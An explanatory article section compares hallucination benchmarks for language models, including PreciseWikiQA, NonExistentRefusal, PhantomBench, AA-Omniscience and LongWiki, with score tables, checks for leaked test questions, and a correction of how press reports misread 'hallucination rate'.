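| Whether a refusal was too cautious | Ask again without the option to decline | The model tries as hard as it would have without being forced |
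| How many correct answers for a relation were guesses | Ask about invented subjects | Wrong answers are failed guesses |
| Whether one particular correct answer was recalled | Ask the question in reverse, if only one answer fits | The reversed question is hard to guess |
| Whether a correct answer depended on visible reasoning | Ask again with reasoning off | The model makes no hidden inference |

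These additions give clearer evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If GPT-5 names Oasis when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, it has almost certainly stored the fact. If it fails to name Oasis, it may still have stored the fact, since it failed about a quarter of the reversed questions on facts it had stored.

Asking the extra questions about a random sample of 100 wrong answers and 100 refusals is enough to estimate what share of each passes the storage test, to within about 10 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 profiling one leading model on all ten questions for each of the 2,150 facts.

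## Comparing the results with tests built to measure hallucination

SimpleQA and PopQA are factuality tests. One way to judge how well they work when adapted to measure hallucination is to compare their results with those of tests designed to measure it.

### PreciseWikiQA

PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer part of HalluLens, is the closest equivalent to an adapted SimpleQA. It generates new questions for each run. Bang and colleagues draw 5,000 articles from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, using the ten bands of link centrality as levels of difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B writes a question about one randomly chosen section of each article, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". In a separate step, the model tries to answer the question from the same section. The test excludes questions that the model can't answer or can answer only in more than ten words.

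Each question comes from the text of a Wikipedia article, so its answer was in the September 4, 2023 snapshot. Annotators checked 250 of the generated answers and found 97.2% correct, about the same accuracy as SimpleQA's handwritten answers.

PreciseWikiQA reports a false refusal rate, an error rate among attempts and the share of questions answered correctly. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

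| Model | Refused | Error rate among attempts | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 74.7% |

Of the 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o had the most correct answers. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one, and Llama scores higher if the penalty is larger.

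Making a model less cautious can add more wrong answers than right ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32 more questions per 100 than Llama 3.1 70B did, giving about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones.

The design may favor the Llama models because Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions, supplied the gold answers and graded the responses. Llama models had four of the five lowest error rates among attempts. Their caution could explain this, but questions written by a model from their own family might also be easier for them, or the grader might accept familiar phrasing more readily. A tester who copies the method should use another developer's model for at least the grading.

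### Does SimpleQA rank models in the same order?

Bang and colleagues report that SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA rank models similarly, which is their main empirical support for using SimpleQA as a proxy. However, neither the paper nor its appendix gives a correlation or a side-by-side comparison. Three models appear in both the HalluLens results and those of Wei and colleagues, so a small check is possible:

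| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among attempts, SimpleQA | 62.0% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Error rate among attempts, PreciseWikiQA | 45.2% | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Refused, SimpleQA | 1.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Refused, PreciseWikiQA | 4.1% | 56.7% | 63.6% |
| Correct, SimpleQA | 38.2% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Correct, PreciseWikiQA | 52.6% | 19.0% | 17.7% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests for refusals and for correct answers. HalluLens treats the error rate among attempted questions as the hallucination rate. GPT-4o has the lowest such rate on both tests, but the order of the two Claude models is reversed.

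The swap is not strong evidence that the tests disagree. Each Claude model attempted only about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions, and the 2.3-point gap between them could be chance. The 4.9-point gap on PreciseWikiQA is probably real. The HalluLens paper also lists Haiku with Sonnet's release date and Sonnet with Haiku's, which may be only a slip in the text. If the researchers also swapped the two models' results, the tests would agree on error rates but disagree on refusals and correct answers.

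Even perfect agreement would prove little, since two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six. The comparison does support the rougher conclusion that, on both tests, the same model almost always answers, the other two usually decline, and GPT-4o's attempts are more reliable. A tester who needs finer distinctions should run both tests on the same models, with the same prompt and grader.

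The error rates on SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA are not interchangeable. All three models did much better on PreciseWikiQA. This was expected, because SimpleQA kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered incorrectly.

### Leaked questions

SimpleQA and PopQA are public, including their answers, so copies can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorized the answers will make fewer errors on the test without becoming less likely to invent facts elsewhere. Under the HalluLens definition, its memorized answers are not hallucinations, because the training data supports them. The measured hallucination rate would therefore be correct for those questions but misleading as an estimate for other questions.

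Fresh questions reduce this risk because a model cannot have memorized questions that did not exist during its training. The drawback is that two laboratories will test their models on different questions, but this matters little in practice because results for the same model varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

Bang and colleagues call the task "ungameable", which goes too far. A developer could use their published method to generate millions of Wikipedia questions and train a model on them. But that would teach the model facts from across Wikipedia, which is better than teaching it the 4,326 answers in SimpleQA.

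It is unclear how far SimpleQA and PopQA have leaked. Bang and colleagues rate resistance to leaks as low for PopQA, medium for SimpleQA and high for their own tests, but they base these ratings on judgment rather than measurement. Haas and colleagues worry that rising SimpleQA scores may partly reflect models fitted to the benchmark's quirks. Their cleaned version doesn't solve this, because its questions come from the same public set.

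A tester can check whether SimpleQA's answers have leaked into a model's training data by using the PreciseWikiQA method to write new questions from the Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites. The new questions will be easier because nobody selected them for difficulty, so the tester also needs scores on both sets from models trained before SimpleQA came out in late 2024. If a newer model's lead over those models is much larger on the published questions than on the new ones, its training data probably included the answers.

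Another approach is to keep most questions secret. Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, choosing them so that models scored about the same on the public part as on the whole test. If models later trained on the public questions, they should score higher on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's current results page, compares 86 models as of October 2026. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Leaks have therefore not raised public scores in general, although one or two models could have benefited without noticeably changing the average.

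### Questions about things that do not exist

Every question in SimpleQA and PopQA has an answer. Neither test can show what a model does when the right response is that there is nothing to describe. HalluLens covers this case with NonExistentRefusal, which asks about invented things in ten different wordings. It has two parts:

- **Mixed names.** The researchers recombined words from real species and medicine names to make 8,000 new ones, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked them against the databases that supplied the originals.
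- **Generated names.** Language models proposed names for businesses, events and products, including the Storyhouse bookstore. The researchers kept 1,950 that a web search could not find.

The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of responses that treat the invented thing as real. Scoring is simpler than on SimpleQA, because a guess cannot be right and no gold answer can be out of date. The grader agreed with human readers on 94.8% of 440 responses.

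GPT-4o had the third-lowest error rate among attempts on PreciseWikiQA, but it ranked tenth of 13 here, accepting 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the generated ones. Qwen2.5 14B ranked 11th on PreciseWikiQA and fourth here. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.62 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). An adapted SimpleQA that reported only the error rate among attempts would probably miss much of a model's tendency to accept these names.

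The refusal rate better predicts how often a model accepts invented names. Models that declined more of the real PreciseWikiQA questions accepted fewer invented names, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer real questions than Llama 3.1 70B, and it accepted 40.8% of the invented names, compared with 24.0% for the older model.

A yes-or-no score misses some differences in tone. When asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model called it a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The response is a hallucination, but it gives the reader more warning than a detailed botanical description would.

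### PhantomBench and the effect of the question

Jung and Gonen (2026) built a larger test of the same kind, *PHANTOMBENCH*, with 62,411 invented terms and names. They made terms by blending and swapping words, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events and works by combining a common pattern with an unrelated phrase, as in "Delta Air train crash". They then searched for each term and name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and dropped any with an exact match.

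OLMo-7B, one of the 23 models tested, was trained on the same version of Dolma that this check searches. For that model, the check compares answers with the actual training data, as the HalluLens definition requires. The search can still miss variants. For example, "constantflow element" has no match, but "constant flow element" might. Removing such cases, which made up 6.9% of a sample, did not change the findings.

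Jung and Gonen asked some questions about whether each invented term exists, and others that assumed it does, such as what it means, when it began or where it is found. The table gives the share of responses in which a model did not abstain, for a subset of the invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
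| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely claimed that an invented term was real when asked directly, but it explained the meaning of two in five. Its errors therefore can't all come from failing to recognize that a term is unfamiliar. A question that assumes the term is real seems to lead the model to assume so too. SimpleQA's questions also assume that their subjects exist, but because the subjects are real, this never causes a visible error.

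Larger and more specialized models did not always hallucinate less. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. When asked where invented events and other entities were located, it had a hallucination rate of 43.1%, compared with 16.1% for the 14-billion version. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated less than its general counterpart on medical terms, while medical and legal versions of Mistral hallucinated more.

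Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about something related. For example, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. An adapted SimpleQA would also miss these errors, because a response can decline the question and still include an invented fact. Testers can estimate how common this is by checking the other claims in a sample of refusals.

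Tests with invented subjects have the opposite weakness to SimpleQA, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall hallucination rate, 7.3%, of the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set, but it refused 83% of the questions with real answers on PreciseWikiQA. In Jung and Gonen's own data, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones.

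The two kinds of test are therefore best used together. A tester who has already invented counterparts for PopQA's subjects to estimate a guessing baseline can reuse them here, this time allowing the model to decline. The tester can then report the share of real questions the model refuses and the share of invented ones it answers, both of which should be low for a well-calibrated model.

Results on invented subjects may also predict behavior on rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts and 0.31 with those for common ones. This is useful because gold answers for very obscure subjects are hard to write. But abstaining is always right for an invented term, whereas a model that abstains on a rare real term may be failing to recall something it learned.

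### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has the most current scores of the tests discussed here, but it is further from the HalluLens definition. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. An automated process then made vague questions more specific. For example, it added a court and a year to a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The process also tested candidate questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so the error rates are inflated for the same reason as SimpleQA's.

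Jackson and colleagues state that they measure reliability against authoritative sources, not training data. They assume that models should be able to state useful facts from such sources, but they do not check whether those facts appeared in a model's training data. A refusal may therefore be the right response, and a wrong answer may repeat something in the training data.

The main index, now called the Net Score, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly, against Claude's 36%, but gave more wrong answers.

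On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly, got 43.7% wrong and left 5.4% unattempted, so 89% of its non-correct responses were wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience the figure was 81%, even though the prompt encouraged it to decline. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, graders and possibly reasoning settings, but on both GPT-5 usually guessed when it didn't know the answer.

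### Current scores and what "hallucination rate" means in the press

Scores have risen a great deal since then. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest reasoning setting, with a Net Score of 67 and 79% of questions correct. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the rise in scores.

A different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% on factual questions". Artificial Analysis calculates the rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so when Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 4.2% of the time. Most readers would take the quoted phrase to mean that the model gives a false answer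 to about four in every 100 questions.

The difference is large. Voss puts Gemini 4 Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. At most 55% of its responses were therefore not correct, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%, so it got no more than about 2.3% of all the questions wrong. In this case, the press report makes the model look worse than it is.

The same misreading would distort Claude Fable 5.2's results far more. Its accuracy of 79% and Net Score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because wrong answers make up about 12 of the 21 responses per 100 that were not correct. A headline saying that it "hallucinates 57% of the time" would overstate its error rate nearly fivefold.

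Which of the two models is better again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it at a penalty between about 1 and 4, depending on its accuracy.

Some writers explain the rate correctly but draw too broad a conclusion from it. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that DeepSeek V4 Pro's 94% rate applies to questions the model couldn't work out. But its summary states that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. That ratio holds only for responses that were not correct. If GPT-5.5 had answered 60% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 had answered 30% correctly, for example, their wrong answers would have been 34% and 20% of all responses, a ratio of 1.8.

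This rate can also make models that know very little look good. On an earlier version of the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It evidently declined almost every question it could not answer, which is good behavior but does not make it a useful source of facts.

Before comparing a published hallucination rate with one from an adapted SimpleQA, a tester should find the formula and recalculate both rates from the counts. If the source gives accuracy and the Net Score, accuracy minus the Net Score is the share of wrong answers, which can be used to approximate the other rates.

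### Do short answers predict long ones?

People often ask language models for explanations rather than single names or dates. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives reliable short answers also writes reliable long ones. HalluLens offers some evidence. It tested the same 13 models on LongWiki, a set of 250 prompts that call for an answer of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion.

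In LongWiki, a grader splits each response into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so that a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. The prompts come from the five easier difficulty bands, because models would decline too many of the harder prompts.

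Across 13 models, the error rate among attempts on PreciseWikiQA has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the share of unsupported claims on LongWiki. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Performance on short answers therefore predicts performance on long ones to some extent, but with large exceptions. Llama 3.1 405B made the fewest errors on short questions but was fourth on long ones, with 43% of its claims unsupported. GPT-4o moved from third to first, with 29% unsupported.

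Llama 3.1 8B fell furthest, from fourth to tenth. It declined 83% of the short questions, presumably answering those it was most confident about. It declined only 23% of the long prompts, and more than half of the claims in its long answers lacked support. A model that is cautious about which questions to answer may not be as cautious in the many small decisions about what to include in a long answer.

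The models' rankings by refusal rate were much more consistent across the two tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, although every model refused less often on LongWiki. An adapted SimpleQA is therefore probably a good guide to which models will most often refuse questions that need long answers, but a weaker guide to how much of a long answer is true.

LongWiki's grading is also less accurate than short-answer grading, which may lower the first correlation. Its verdicts matched human labels for only 76.8% of 500 claims. The search for passages missed relevant evidence 15.4% of the time, and about 5% of claims could not be settled from Wikipedia. LongWiki counts unverified claims as hallucinations, so some of the claims it marks as unsupported are true and may well have been in the training data.

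SimpleQA, PopQA, PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki consist of single questions with no earlier exchange, so they don't measure whether a model repeats and builds on its own mistakes in a conversation, or accepts a false statement that a user made several messages ago. The PhantomBench results give some reason for concern, because models invented more when a question contained a false assumption, and users make many assumptions in a long conversation.

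### What each test adds

| Test | What it adds to an adapted SimpleQA or PopQA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | New questions for each run, each from a known passage in Wikipedia | One Llama model writes the questions and grades the answers |
| NonExistentRefusal | Shows whether a model describes things that do not exist | A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score |
| PhantomBench | Shows how wording affects invention, and includes a model with searchable training data | Same as NonExistentRefusal, and some "invented" terms have real variants |
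| AA-Omniscience | Current scores, professional subjects and mostly secret questions | Does not check whether the facts were in the training data |
| LongWiki | Measures unsupported claims in answers of a paragraph or more | Grading disagrees with people on almost a quarter of claims |
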